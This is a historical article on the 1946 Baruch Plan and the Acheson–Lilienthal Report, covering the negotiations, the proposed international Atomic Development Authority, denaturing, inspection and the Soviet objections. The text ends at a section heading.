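# The Baruch Plan: The Failed 1946 Offer to Put Atomic Energy under International Control

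## How atomic energy came before the United Nations

The Baruch Plan was a United States proposal for the international control of atomic energy, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to an atomic bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would keep them until the system of control was working and then give them up. The Soviet Union refused, the talks continued until 1949 without an agreement, and both countries went on to build nuclear arsenals. The episode is still studied because influential people inside the state that held the monopoly seriously considered giving it up, which is rare, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

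### Fissionable material

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the material sits close together, this chain reaction grows into an explosion within about a millionth of a second. Few substances can sustain such a chain reaction. The two that mattered in 1946 were uranium-235 and plutonium, which diplomats at the time called fissionable material.

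Obtaining either material is the hard step. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same but cannot sustain the explosion, so a plant has to separate the two by a weight difference of about one per cent. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, did this in enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, described two of the methods years later in The New York Review of Books. In one, called diffusion, pumps forced a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules crossed slightly more often. The other sent uranium atoms through a vacuum to concentrate the lighter ones. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, and the project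 built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make it. Designing the bomb also took ingenuity, but the plants used most of the money and labour.

Those plants also have civilian uses. A reactor that produces heat for electricity also produces plutonium in its fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the State Department study of March 1946 from which Baruch worked, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". According to a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the State Department's published records, any nation that produced atomic energy for industry would be "within a short step" of the bomb. A treaty that only banned bombs would therefore leave every signatory with the means to make them, and its neighbours would have little assurance beyond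 its promise not to.

### Bohr, Bush and Stimson

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, raised the control of atomic energy with heads of government before there was a bomb. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in England how far the Manhattan Project had progressed, and concluded that the wartime alliance would give way to an arms race unless the allies first agreed on control. He saw Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, parts of which he made public in the *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted an early and private approach to the Soviet government, but left open how inspection would work and what would become of existing weapons.

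Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the note they initialled at Hyde Park, New York, that September, rejects telling the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to an international agreement. It also orders enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood, because Bohr had asked them to talk to Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, and not to the world. Bohr tried again in March 1945, with a warning that is relevant to the failed offer of 1946. He wrote that if the allies waited until rival programmes were well advanced, a later offer might have "the appearance of an attempt to coercion", and no great nation would accept it. Roosevelt died in April, and Oppenheimer never found out whether he had read what Bohr wrote.

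Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, and his colleague in that work James Conant, the president of Harvard, reached a view similar to Bohr's for more practical reasons. Bush suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American possession. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 25 September 1944, he feared that this would drive the Soviet Union to start a secret effort of its own and perhaps lead to a clash in twenty years. A few days later, Bush and Conant's joint memorandum added to Bohr's appeal an estimate that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, and a proposal for inspection by an international organisation with free access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, nobody forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

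Harry Truman, who succeeded Roosevelt, inherited no settled policy and knew nothing of the Hyde Park note. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up a committee to advise on the bomb, and its members disagreed about nearly everything to do with Moscow. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to press ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to manage. The committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb and suggested that he might mention future talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and remarked that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not mention talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so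 the years of secrecy had hidden little from him, though they had perhaps given him no sign that his allies meant to share.

At Potsdam Stimson had advised going slowly until the Soviet Union gave its citizens real constitutional rights, but by September he had changed his mind. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued that if the United States went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and a desperate secret arms race would follow. He proposed a direct offer to Moscow, after talks with Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the consent of the others. Stimson accepted the risk that the Soviet Union might get its bomb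 a little sooner, since he thought it would get one in four to twenty years anyway. Above all, he stressed that the offer should not go through a conference of many nations, because he doubted that the Soviet government would take the views of small states seriously.

Truman instead dealt first with Britain and Canada, the partners in the wartime project, and then with the United Nations.

### From Washington to Moscow, November and December 1945

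Before the Washington meeting with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Bush gave Byrnes the first plan to arrange control in stages. A United Nations agency would begin by spreading scientific information and opening basic research to visitors. Next would come inspection and a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret industrial methods. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use only after these steps. Asked what should happen to the bombs in the meantime, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the United States could keep making the explosive material but store it as bars instead of assembling it into weapons. It could later invite international inspectors to look at the bars. They thought the only drawback was that the country would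 need some time to turn the bars into weapons.

Truman, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King issued their Agreed Declaration on 15 November, and Truman read it to reporters (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders conceded that no single nation could keep a monopoly of the weapon and that no adequate military defence against it existed. They offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that would do the same. They would withhold industrial know-how, much of which could also be used to make bombs, until there were "effective enforceable safeguards". They proposed that a United Nations commission work out the details in stages, each of which would build confidence for the next.

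Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow, where the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met from 16 to 26 December. By then State Department officials had loosened Bush's scheme so that one stage could begin before the previous one ended. Oppenheimer recalled that Byrnes was "touchingly afraid" the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb. The Soviets were far less eager than he was to discuss the subject, and had put it last on the agenda. On 22 December Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the idea of a commission with one change. He wanted it to answer to the Security Council because the United Nations Charter gave the Council the main responsibility for peace, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). The final text gave him most of what he wanted.

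### The Commission and the veto

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly, in its very first resolution, created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (from here on, the Commission). It took the four tasks almost word for word from the Agreed Declaration. The Commission was to make proposals for:

- exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to keep its use peaceful;
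- removing atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- protecting states that kept the rules against those that broke or evaded them, through inspection and other safeguards.

Nothing in the list settles whether disarmament or control should come first, and that was to become a main point of dispute.

The Commission's twelve members in 1946 were Canada and the eleven states on the Security Council. The Council's permanent members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and the other six were Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution on Atomic Energy* required the Commission to send its reports and recommendations to the Council and to take directions from it in matters of security.

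Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a decision on a question of substance, however many states support it. The General Assembly has no veto, and in 1946 most of its members were politically closer to Washington than to Moscow. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* therefore treats Molotov's amendment as much more than procedural. The Commission decided by simple majority, so the Soviet delegate could lose every vote there, but the Soviet Union could still block the Commission's recommendations in the Council.

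### Acheson, Lilienthal and Baruch

The United States had now called for safeguards without having worked out what they were. According to Oppenheimer, Byrnes appointed a committee to devise some because two leading senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Tom Connally, had asked what the word meant. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Acheson wanted technical advice, so the committee was given a five-member board of consultants. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who also chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the board's physicist, and the other three members came from industry. The consultants followed Oppenheimer's lead and recommended an international authority that would do the dangerous work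 itself. Acheson's committee sent their report to Byrnes on 17 March 1946.

On the same day, Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune on Wall Street and had advised presidents of both parties since the First World War. He had no particular knowledge of atomic energy. Truman and Byrnes chose him with Congress in mind. Its members were still arguing over a domestic atomic energy law, and many of them disliked the idea of releasing information to anyone. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a House of Representatives committee, concludes that the appointment was apparently meant to give the administration more room to negotiate, since Congress trusted Baruch with the country's security. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing, once the committee had written assurance that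 there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

Baruch resented the State Department's release of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in late March as a basis for public discussion. He thought people would take the report for settled policy and him for a "messenger boy". He felt sure that his own views would count only after talks with Truman and Byrnes, and Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much authority he had received. He asked Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly so that they could oppose him in public if they had to. Baruch relied instead on associates from business, among them the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt. Hancock thought scientists too "unbending" for diplomacy. Even so, after some months of argument, Baruch kept most of the report. His largest addition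 was a demand that violators face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

### The spring of 1946

While the Americans were deciding what to offer, the wartime alliance was breaking down. In February the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic secrets. Later that month George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, argued in a cable to Washington, known as the Long Telegram, that the Soviet leaders did not believe in lasting coexistence with the West. On 2 March the Soviet Union missed an agreed deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran. Three days later Churchill, by then out of office, spoke in Missouri of an "iron curtain" across Europe. Lilienthal's consultants wrote their report during these weeks.

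Iran took its complaint to the Security Council with American support, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate who would answer Baruch in June, walked out of the debate. The Soviet troops left Iran in May, but that month the American military governor in Germany halted reparations deliveries to the Soviet Union, and the foreign ministers broke off a meeting in Paris without agreeing on the peace treaties.

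Meanwhile, the American army had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April, according to Wu. About 1.4 million remained at the end of June. Many Americans looked to the bomb to make up for the lost troops. Giving up the bomb would have weakened the United States more in June 1946 than in September 1945, when Stimson wrote his memorandum, and Stalin had less reason to believe that the Americans would do it.

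### Timeline, 1946 to 1949

The negotiations outlasted Baruch, who resigned at the turn of the year, by almost three years.

- 14 June 1946: Baruch presented the American plan at the Commission's opening session.
- 19 June 1946: Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months.
- 1 August 1946: Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.
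- 31 December 1946: The Commission sent the Security Council its first report, which largely followed the American plan. Ten members had voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained.
- 10 March 1947: The Security Council, unable to agree, sent the question back to the Commission.
- September 1947: The Commission issued a second report. This time the Soviet Union voted against.
- May 1948: In its third report the Commission declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work.
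- 22 June 1948: The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports.
- 4 November 1948: The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, in a resolution that bound nobody.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.
- November 1949: The General Assembly agreed to suspend the Commission's work.

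## What the international authority would have owned and run

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

When Lilienthal's consultants first met in January 1946, most proposals for controlling atomic energy called for a treaty outlawing the bomb and inspections to verify compliance. Nations would continue to mine uranium and run reactors, but only for peaceful purposes. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the same idea in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. After studying this approach with help from a technical committee that advised the War Department, they unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

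One difficulty was the amount of checking required. Uranium can reach a bomb by several routes, each with several steps, and the consultants thought no single checkpoint reliable enough to replace the others. If a nation ran its own diffusion plant for enriching uranium, inspectors would need to number about 300 to have any real hope of catching a diversion of material to bombs. They would have to question employees of every rank as well as read instruments and accounts. Someone would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else. They also expected that sooner or later some government would obstruct, bribe or threaten the inspectors, or be accused of doing so.

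They also doubted that able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the engineers they were checking, and could hardly look for a process they had never heard of. The consultants were probably too pessimistic about recruitment. Wu noted in 1972 that the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, were professionals who specialised in checking nuclear material and were not also atomic researchers.

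The consultants were most concerned about rivalry between nations. Under a ban with inspection, they reasoned, every country would still have the means to make bombs, and fear that a neighbour might cheat would be a reason to cheat first. More inspectors would not remove that fear, and their questions might well add to it. This was a political judgement, as the consultants acknowledged, and nobody had yet tried atomic inspection between rival powers. The rest of their design depended on this judgement, because if rivalry under inspection were tolerable, there would be much less reason to take the plants away from nations.

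### One owner for the dangerous work

The Baruch Plan proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous atomic work itself. Nations and their citizens would lose the legal right to do it.

If nations may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore is going. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine breaks the treaty as soon as it opens, whatever its owner means to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The same rule would apply to a reactor that made plutonium or a plant that enriched uranium. The consultants thought it far easier to discover a forbidden operation than to detect misuse inside a lawful one.

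Ownership was also meant to deal with the problem of ignorant and unwilling inspectors. The Authority's engineers would build reactors and look for new ore. The consultants thought this work would attract good people, and it would teach the engineers what a hidden plant might look like. The Authority could also choose its methods to make checking easier. It might leave a deposit in the ground because the ore would be hard to account for, or prefer one way of enriching uranium to another because it was easier to audit.

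The authority's plants would still be on national territory, where the host country could seize them. The consultants would have spread the plants among countries so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its territory, and they regarded an open seizure as another warning. A plant that a state built in secret would be harder to deal with, because it would give no warning unless someone discovered it.

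### From the mine to the reactor

**Mines.** The consultants began with ore because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, another heavy metal, cannot do so by itself, but a reactor started with enough uranium can turn it into bomb material. The Authority would therefore own or lease every useful deposit of either metal, and its own staff would do all the mining instead of licensing others to do it.

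The authority's geologists would survey the world continuously to find new deposits and detect mining by anyone else. This was the only systematic, large-scale inspection in the plan. The geologists would need access to every country and the right to return to any region if new knowledge gave them reason to. The consultants hoped the search area would shrink as surveys ruled places out, because experts believed that rich ores occur only under very special geological conditions.

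That was optimistic. In August 1946 General Groves told Baruch's delegation that nations would mine low-grade deposits because of uranium's military value, and that somebody might one day extract uranium from seawater (Department of State, *Notes of a Meeting*, 1946). Wu points out that in the following years uranium turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

The Authority would also own and run the refineries that turn ore into metal or salts, and own the stocks they produced. It would sell by-products such as vanadium and radium, and supply the few existing commercial users of uranium and thorium. In its own mines and refineries it would mainly need good accounts, to show that no material was missing. Any private stock of ore outside them would be evidence of a violation.

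**Production plants.** The Authority would own and operate every plant that made fissionable material, eventually including Oak Ridge and Hanford. This covered uranium enrichment plants, the reactors that made plutonium, and the chemical works that extracted the plutonium from the reactor fuel. The consultants considered these the most dangerous facilities of all. The Authority would design them to hold as little bomb-ready material as good engineering allowed, and it would keep ownership of what they produced, wherever it went.

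Nations could own and run certain kinds of reactors. A government would submit a design to the Authority, which would approve it or suggest changes, then license construction and lease the fuel. The Authority would presumably deal only with governments, which would pass the fuel on to their universities and companies.

A small research reactor would need little watching, because even a dozen in one country would not make enough plutonium for a bomb. A power reactor, which the consultants imagined at 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, would get frequent visits from engineers who also gave the operators technical advice. The engineers would want to be sure that nobody could put uranium or thorium inside the reactor, where it would turn into new bomb material. One precaution was to build the structural parts of iron or lead and make them impossible to remove. The lease would give the engineers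 the right to enter.

**Bomb research.** The plan aimed to abolish atomic bombs, but the Authority alone would still study atomic explosives. The consultants worried that somebody might invent a bomb that used materials they had classed as safe, and they wanted the Authority to discover any such bomb first.

If the Authority suspected something in a place that neither its surveys nor its leases entitled it to enter, it would have to make its case to an outside body, perhaps the International Court. If the Court was satisfied, it might ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants offered this as one possible procedure that would not intrude too far on national sovereignty.

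### The line between safe and dangerous

Making a bomb means solving three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissionable material of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of these, or could do so after a small alteration. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous, even though turning its ore into a bomb took much more work elsewhere.

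The consultants considered it safe to use radioactive tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that researchers follow through a body or an industrial process. They also considered an installation safe if its fissionable material was denatured and too little for a bomb, provided it did not make much new material. With some supervision, they were ready to accept installations whose material was either denatured or too little for a bomb. This allowed power reactors, which would hold a good deal of denatured fuel. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change as knowledge advanced, and gave the Authority the job of reviewing it.

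The planners decided against giving the Authority a complete monopoly because they thought it would irritate people, upset industry, and so lose support. They also wanted plenty of scientists outside the Authority to keep it from becoming inbred. Nations and companies could have owned reactors and done any atomic research except on explosives. An encyclopedia article, *Baruch Plan*, is therefore wrong to call the international body "the sole owner of that technology". No nation could have legally owned a nuclear weapon once the plan was in full operation, although the same article says the report did not propose to outlaw them.

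The national reactors would have depended on the Authority, because only its plants could make their fuel. Those plants would also have generated power. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe national reactor required about one kilowatt from the Authority's dangerous ones, so roughly half of all atomic power would have remained an international monopoly. The consultants did not expect the Authority to have enough fuel to license any power reactors for several years.

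### Denaturing and the April correction

Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element to fissionable material, so that it still works in a reactor but no longer makes a good bomb. Isotopes of one element are chemically alike, so ordinary chemical processes cannot remove the addition. The obvious choice for uranium-235 is uranium-238, which the plants at Oak Ridge had removed with great difficulty. The consultants wrote that denatured material was useless for effective explosives by any known method. To restore it, a nation would need a complicated plant, smaller than Oak Ridge but still large. A nation that took the fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

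Secrecy prevented the consultants from explaining the technical details, and some of the public thought denaturing gave much stronger protection than it did. Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists to clear this up, and the State Department released their statement on 9 April, twelve days after it published the report. The twelve signatories included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both helped write the report.

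The scientists cautioned that denaturing does not work equally well on every material, and that in some cases a bomb would still be possible, though much less effective. They estimated that a nation would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and treat enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had the plants. They therefore thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

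They also pointed out, correctly, that the report had never offered denaturing as a sufficient safeguard. The consultants had warned that new discoveries might make denatured material usable. But the correction weakened the case for national power reactors, since denaturing was the main reason for calling them safe. Baruch trusted denaturing even less. He told the Commission in June that the public seemed to have overestimated it, and that denatured materials needed safeguards of their own.

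Wu's 1972 judgment that denaturing remained undemonstrated in practice is too harsh for uranium, since most power reactors now run on uranium containing too much uranium-238 to be made into a bomb without further enrichment. But uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor. If it is the denaturant, the consultants were wrong to give an assurance that a power reactor with no additional uranium or thorium in it would make no new fissionable material.

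Ships were another awkward case. According to the Department of State, the physicist Richard Tolman said at the August meeting that atomic engines for ships looked promising. Hancock objected that a battleship's reactor could make fissionable material. Admiral Turner thought it absurd to encourage atomic freighters while forbidding atomic warships. The consultants had been willing to license power plants, and a ship's reactor is one, but it would be at sea and under a navy's control.

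### What Baruch changed

Baruch's speech of 14 June set out the American plan in fourteen numbered clauses, several of them close to the consultants' wording. The two documents compare as follows on ownership and control.

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining. | The Authority has "dominion" over supplies. The form of control depends on the deposit. |
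| Plants that make fissionable material | The Authority owns and runs them. | The Authority has complete managerial control and owns the product. The clause leaves open who owns the plant. |
| Private and national industry | Nations and companies get as wide a licensed field as safety allows. | Licences cover research, tracers and "to some extent" power. The Authority interferes as little as possible with existing business, but national atomic agencies are subordinate to it where necessary. |
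| Research on explosives | Only the Authority may do it. | Only the Authority may do it. |
| Inspection | Access comes with surveys and leases. Elsewhere the Authority might have to apply through a court. | The Authority's qualified staff must have adequate freedom to enter and leave. The clause mentions no court. |

The clause on mines departs furthest from the report, and Wu explains how it came about. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, did not believe that one body could manage every source of uranium. Mining companies approached Baruch with the same objection. One executive warned that an international administration would upset wages and that a multinational staff would be very hard to manage. Hancock added that some countries obtained uranium as a by-product of economically important mines and would never hand those mines over. He preferred more inspection to ownership.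 Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the discussion ended there.

Baruch avoided the dispute by using the word "dominion", which could mean almost anything. A later American memorandum specified that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium that anyone produced, but that nations could go on mining under its controls. The Commission's first report, in December 1946, likewise did not insist on international ownership of mines or of ore still in the ground, and its proposed controls would begin when the ore left the ground. The second report, in September 1947, ruled out any national or private ownership of ore supplies, nuclear fuel or dangerous plants, and would have the international agency hold them in trust for the nations that signed.

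The compromise spared the mining companies but brought back a problem the consultants had tried to remove. If a nation may run a uranium mine, the mine's existence is no longer a warning, and somebody has to check that all its ore reaches the Authority. Baruch's clause on inspection nevertheless repeated the consultants' argument that any dangerous operation by others would be an "unambiguous danger signal". That was still true of reactors and enrichment plants, but among mines it was true only of those outside the system.

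Some of the report's own sponsors agreed with Baruch on access. When Acheson's committee first saw the consultants' draft, Conant and Groves thought it played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. McCloy wondered whether the plan could be used to open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think a scheme for atomic energy could settle the basic quarrels with Moscow. Lilienthal made some changes, but the report remained negative about inspection.

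Baruch kept the promise to release information step by step, and if anything he asked for more inspection than the consultants had. His main amendments concerned mines and, above all, punishment. Short summaries of the two plans tend to blur these differences. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in its introduction to Acheson's covering letter, describes the report as a call for shared knowledge and inspections, and adds that Baruch amended "these terms". OSTI's *international control*, an Energy Department history, comes closer when it describes a system that relied less on inspection than on an organisation with ownership rights over materials and plants, although the worldwide survey for ore is the large exception.

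### Could a secret plant have stayed hidden?

The consultants conceded that a determined government could hide a single illegal operation by camouflaging it or putting it somewhere remote. But to threaten anyone, the government would need mines, refineries, production plants and a weapons laboratory, and they believed an effort of that size would be impossible to hide. There were no satellites in 1946, so the Authority would have had to detect such a programme from the ground.

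Mining was the best place to look for violations, because an illegal mine is visible and the Authority's geologists would know better than anyone where to expect one. But a country might have hidden ore before the first survey or, under Baruch's version, kept back some of the output of a lawful mine. Searching for illegal mines would not reveal a plant supplied in either way.

An enrichment plant would use a great deal of electricity, so the consultants suggested that the Authority use its own work on power stations to keep track of who needed power and how much. This would work best where a huge new load stood out. But Groves, who had built Oak Ridge and had signed the letter that sent the report to Byrnes, said at the August meeting that any process used at Oak Ridge would be easy to conceal inside one of the larger American factories. His remark survives as one sentence in the minutes,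 without figures, and he may have had a smaller operation in mind than the wartime one. Still, hardly anyone was better placed to judge. Turner's answer was to open all American factories to inspection if other countries did the same. He saw trade secrets as the chief obstacle.

The consultants admitted that the bulk and power consumption of Oak Ridge were "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges, which several countries later developed, enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs, and they fit into much smaller buildings. A large plutonium reactor is harder to disguise because its operators must get rid of a great deal of heat.

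People might also have given a secret programme away. It would need hundreds of trained scientists and engineers, and colleagues abroad might notice that they had stopped publishing or changed jobs. The consultants hoped that the Authority's staff would notice such changes by working alongside scientists everywhere. That would have been difficult in the Soviet Union, which was virtually closed between 1946 and 1954 to foreigners who were neither diplomats nor Communists, according to a historian whom Wu quotes. Conant had learned nothing about Soviet atomic work on a visit to Moscow, and partly for that reason Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb about three years later. The Authority should have done better than Byrnes because it would have had geologists and engineers inside the country, but he had underestimated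 the Soviet programme despite its size.

If the Authority had put several such clues together, the consultants' scheme might have required it to persuade a court before it could ask to see the building. The government could have used the time to move equipment, or refused access. Baruch's clause on access would have been quicker if governments had honoured it.

A government with a hidden enrichment plant could also have undermined the licensed reactors by taking its leased fuel and removing the denaturant. The Authority's engineers would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but by the scientists' April estimate, other countries would then have had only some months before bombs began to appear in significant numbers.

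## What other countries would have received, and who would have decided

A country that joined the Baruch Plan would have given up control of its uranium and its most dangerous plants. In return, it would have gained some protection against other countries' bombs and a share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In 1946 most of those uses were small or a long way off, and the Authority would have decided who got the fuel for them.

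### Information, isotopes and power

The United States first offered information. Other countries would have gained little from much of the basic science because, as Barnard and colleagues acknowledged, competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings behind the bomb. Industrial know-how was worth far more, but the United States proposed to give it to the Authority, not to governments. Other countries would have learned it mainly through the engineers they sent to work there. Acheson's committee estimated the military value of one small part of the information, the facts delegates would need to judge whether the plan could work. For a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five years, those facts might save as much as a year.

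Radioactive tracers were the most immediate benefit. The consultants relied on an unpublished report by a panel of scientists that included Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer. The panel thought atomic energy would probably be worth more as a research tool than as a source of power, and would not have been astonished if its greatest benefit turned out to be treating cancer or understanding living things better. Tracers were also easy to share. The Authority's large reactors would produce them as a by-product, and the consultants wanted national and private laboratories to chemically separate and purify them.

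A research reactor would have given a country's hospitals and universities useful isotopes that decay too quickly to be shipped from a distant plant. Even a small reactor would also have supplied neutrons and gamma rays at an intensity no earlier source could match. The consultants expected licences for research reactors to be among the first the Authority issued.

Electric power attracted more public interest, and it was the most speculative item on the list. The panel found no serious limit in the supply or cost of fuel. It expected large power units to be proven within a few years but thought fitting them into the economy would take much longer. It thought atomic power would supplement coal and oil rather than replace them, and it saw no scientific basis for atomic cars or aircraft. No reactor generated electricity in 1946. The Hanford reactors ran too cool to do so, and the Authority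 would have had to design hotter ones before it had any electricity to share.

The first reactor to supply a public grid began doing so on 27 June 1954 at Obninsk, near Moscow, with an output of about 5,000 kilowatts. The Soviet Union built it without the Authority's help, though an international authority with American engineers and money might have got there sooner. A government that accepted the offer in 1946 would have had to give up control of its uranium at once for electricity that was perhaps eight years away.

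### Who would have shared it out

Because a power reactor uses up its fuel, a country that came to rely on atomic electricity would have needed the Authority to keep renewing its lease. The consultants asked how the Authority should divide fuel among countries, what it should charge, and how it could take back an activity it had already licensed if a new discovery showed it was dangerous. They thought these problems manageable but mostly left the answers to the negotiators.

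They did suggest one way to allocate the licensed power reactors, which was to let interested countries bid for them. Countries with expensive electricity would offer more than those with plenty of coal or waterpower, so the reactors would go where they saved the most. This makes economic sense if every bidder has money, but a poor country with no coal might have needed a reactor badly and still been outbid.

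For the Authority's own plants, which would also generate power, the consultants put security first. The Authority would decide which countries got a plant, and each chosen country could then pick a site to suit its industry. The Authority would hand over the electricity, or just the steam, at the plant, and the government would decide how to distribute and use it. The charter and the Authority would determine the price.

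The Authority's powers over ore would have interfered more in countries' internal affairs. If the world's mines could produce more ore than was needed, the Authority would have had to choose which ones to work. A country could therefore have let in foreign geologists, learned that it had rich deposits, and then seen the Authority leave them unmined. Someone would also have had to settle the compensation for deposits the Authority took over.

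All this made it important who would run the Authority, but the American proposals were vague about that. The consultants suggested that the Security Council might oversee it, roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and they wanted its staff to come from many countries. They did not propose a voting rule or say which decisions would need the consent of individual nations. During the drafting of the Commission's first report, Mexico proposed that the treaty deny every government a veto over the Authority's work, including its inspections. According to United Nations records (1946), the drafting committee passed this on to the full Commission as a point still in dispute. The proposal went beyond Baruch's demand that there be no veto over punishment, since it also covered routine business.

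Without a veto, the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted. In the Commission, the best guide to how the Authority might have voted, only Poland had joined the Soviet Union in declining to support the American plan. A similar majority in the Authority could have decided which Soviet mines to work, how much fuel Soviet reactors received and whether the country got a production plant.

### The strategic balance

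The consultants understood why a share of isotopes and electricity might not satisfy other governments. They wrote that because Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, other nations could only trust America's peaceful purposes or start secret programmes of their own. Countries that feared the United States would feel safer only when the Authority had put similar plants inside their borders.

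The consultants wanted the charter to include a plan for spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, to keep what they called a "strategic balance" among nations if the system failed. If a government seized the reactors and plutonium on its territory, the Authority could not stop it by force, and a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But other governments could then take over similar plants within their reach. The consultants estimated that a year or more would pass before anyone had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and they counted on stocks being small and diluted to ensure that delay.

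Placing plutonium plants in other countries was the only part of the design that shared power as well as benefits. A leased research reactor would be useful only while the Authority supplied it, but if the Authority collapsed, a government with a plutonium plant on its territory could use it to make bombs. The plan was meant to rid the world of atomic weapons, yet it would have put the means of making them in countries that had none. The consultants accepted this because they thought a monopoly by one country would frighten the others more.

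It is hard to judge how well the balance would have worked, because nobody specified it. The consultants' promise that none of "the major powers" need feel insecure did not cover a small country whose neighbour had a plutonium plant. If the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had each received equal plants, Soviet planners would probably have counted three Western plants against their one. Equal plants would also not have given each country an equal chance in a race to rebuild. The consultants listed among America's advantages a large body of people skilled in making bombs, and experience that comes only from doing it. Soviet engineers could have learned to run a plutonium plant by working for the Authority, but that would not have taught them everything they needed to make a weapon.

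Baruch kept the idea in his speech but gave it only two short sentences, saying that the dangerous activities should be distributed throughout the world and that stockpiles of raw and fissionable materials should not be centralised. He did not explain what a country would gain from this if the agreement broke down, and he gave no numbers or locations. He was also less sure of the warning time. He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The new plants would take years to build, and until they were running, the only large plants would be American.

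### The Soviet objection to a foreign majority

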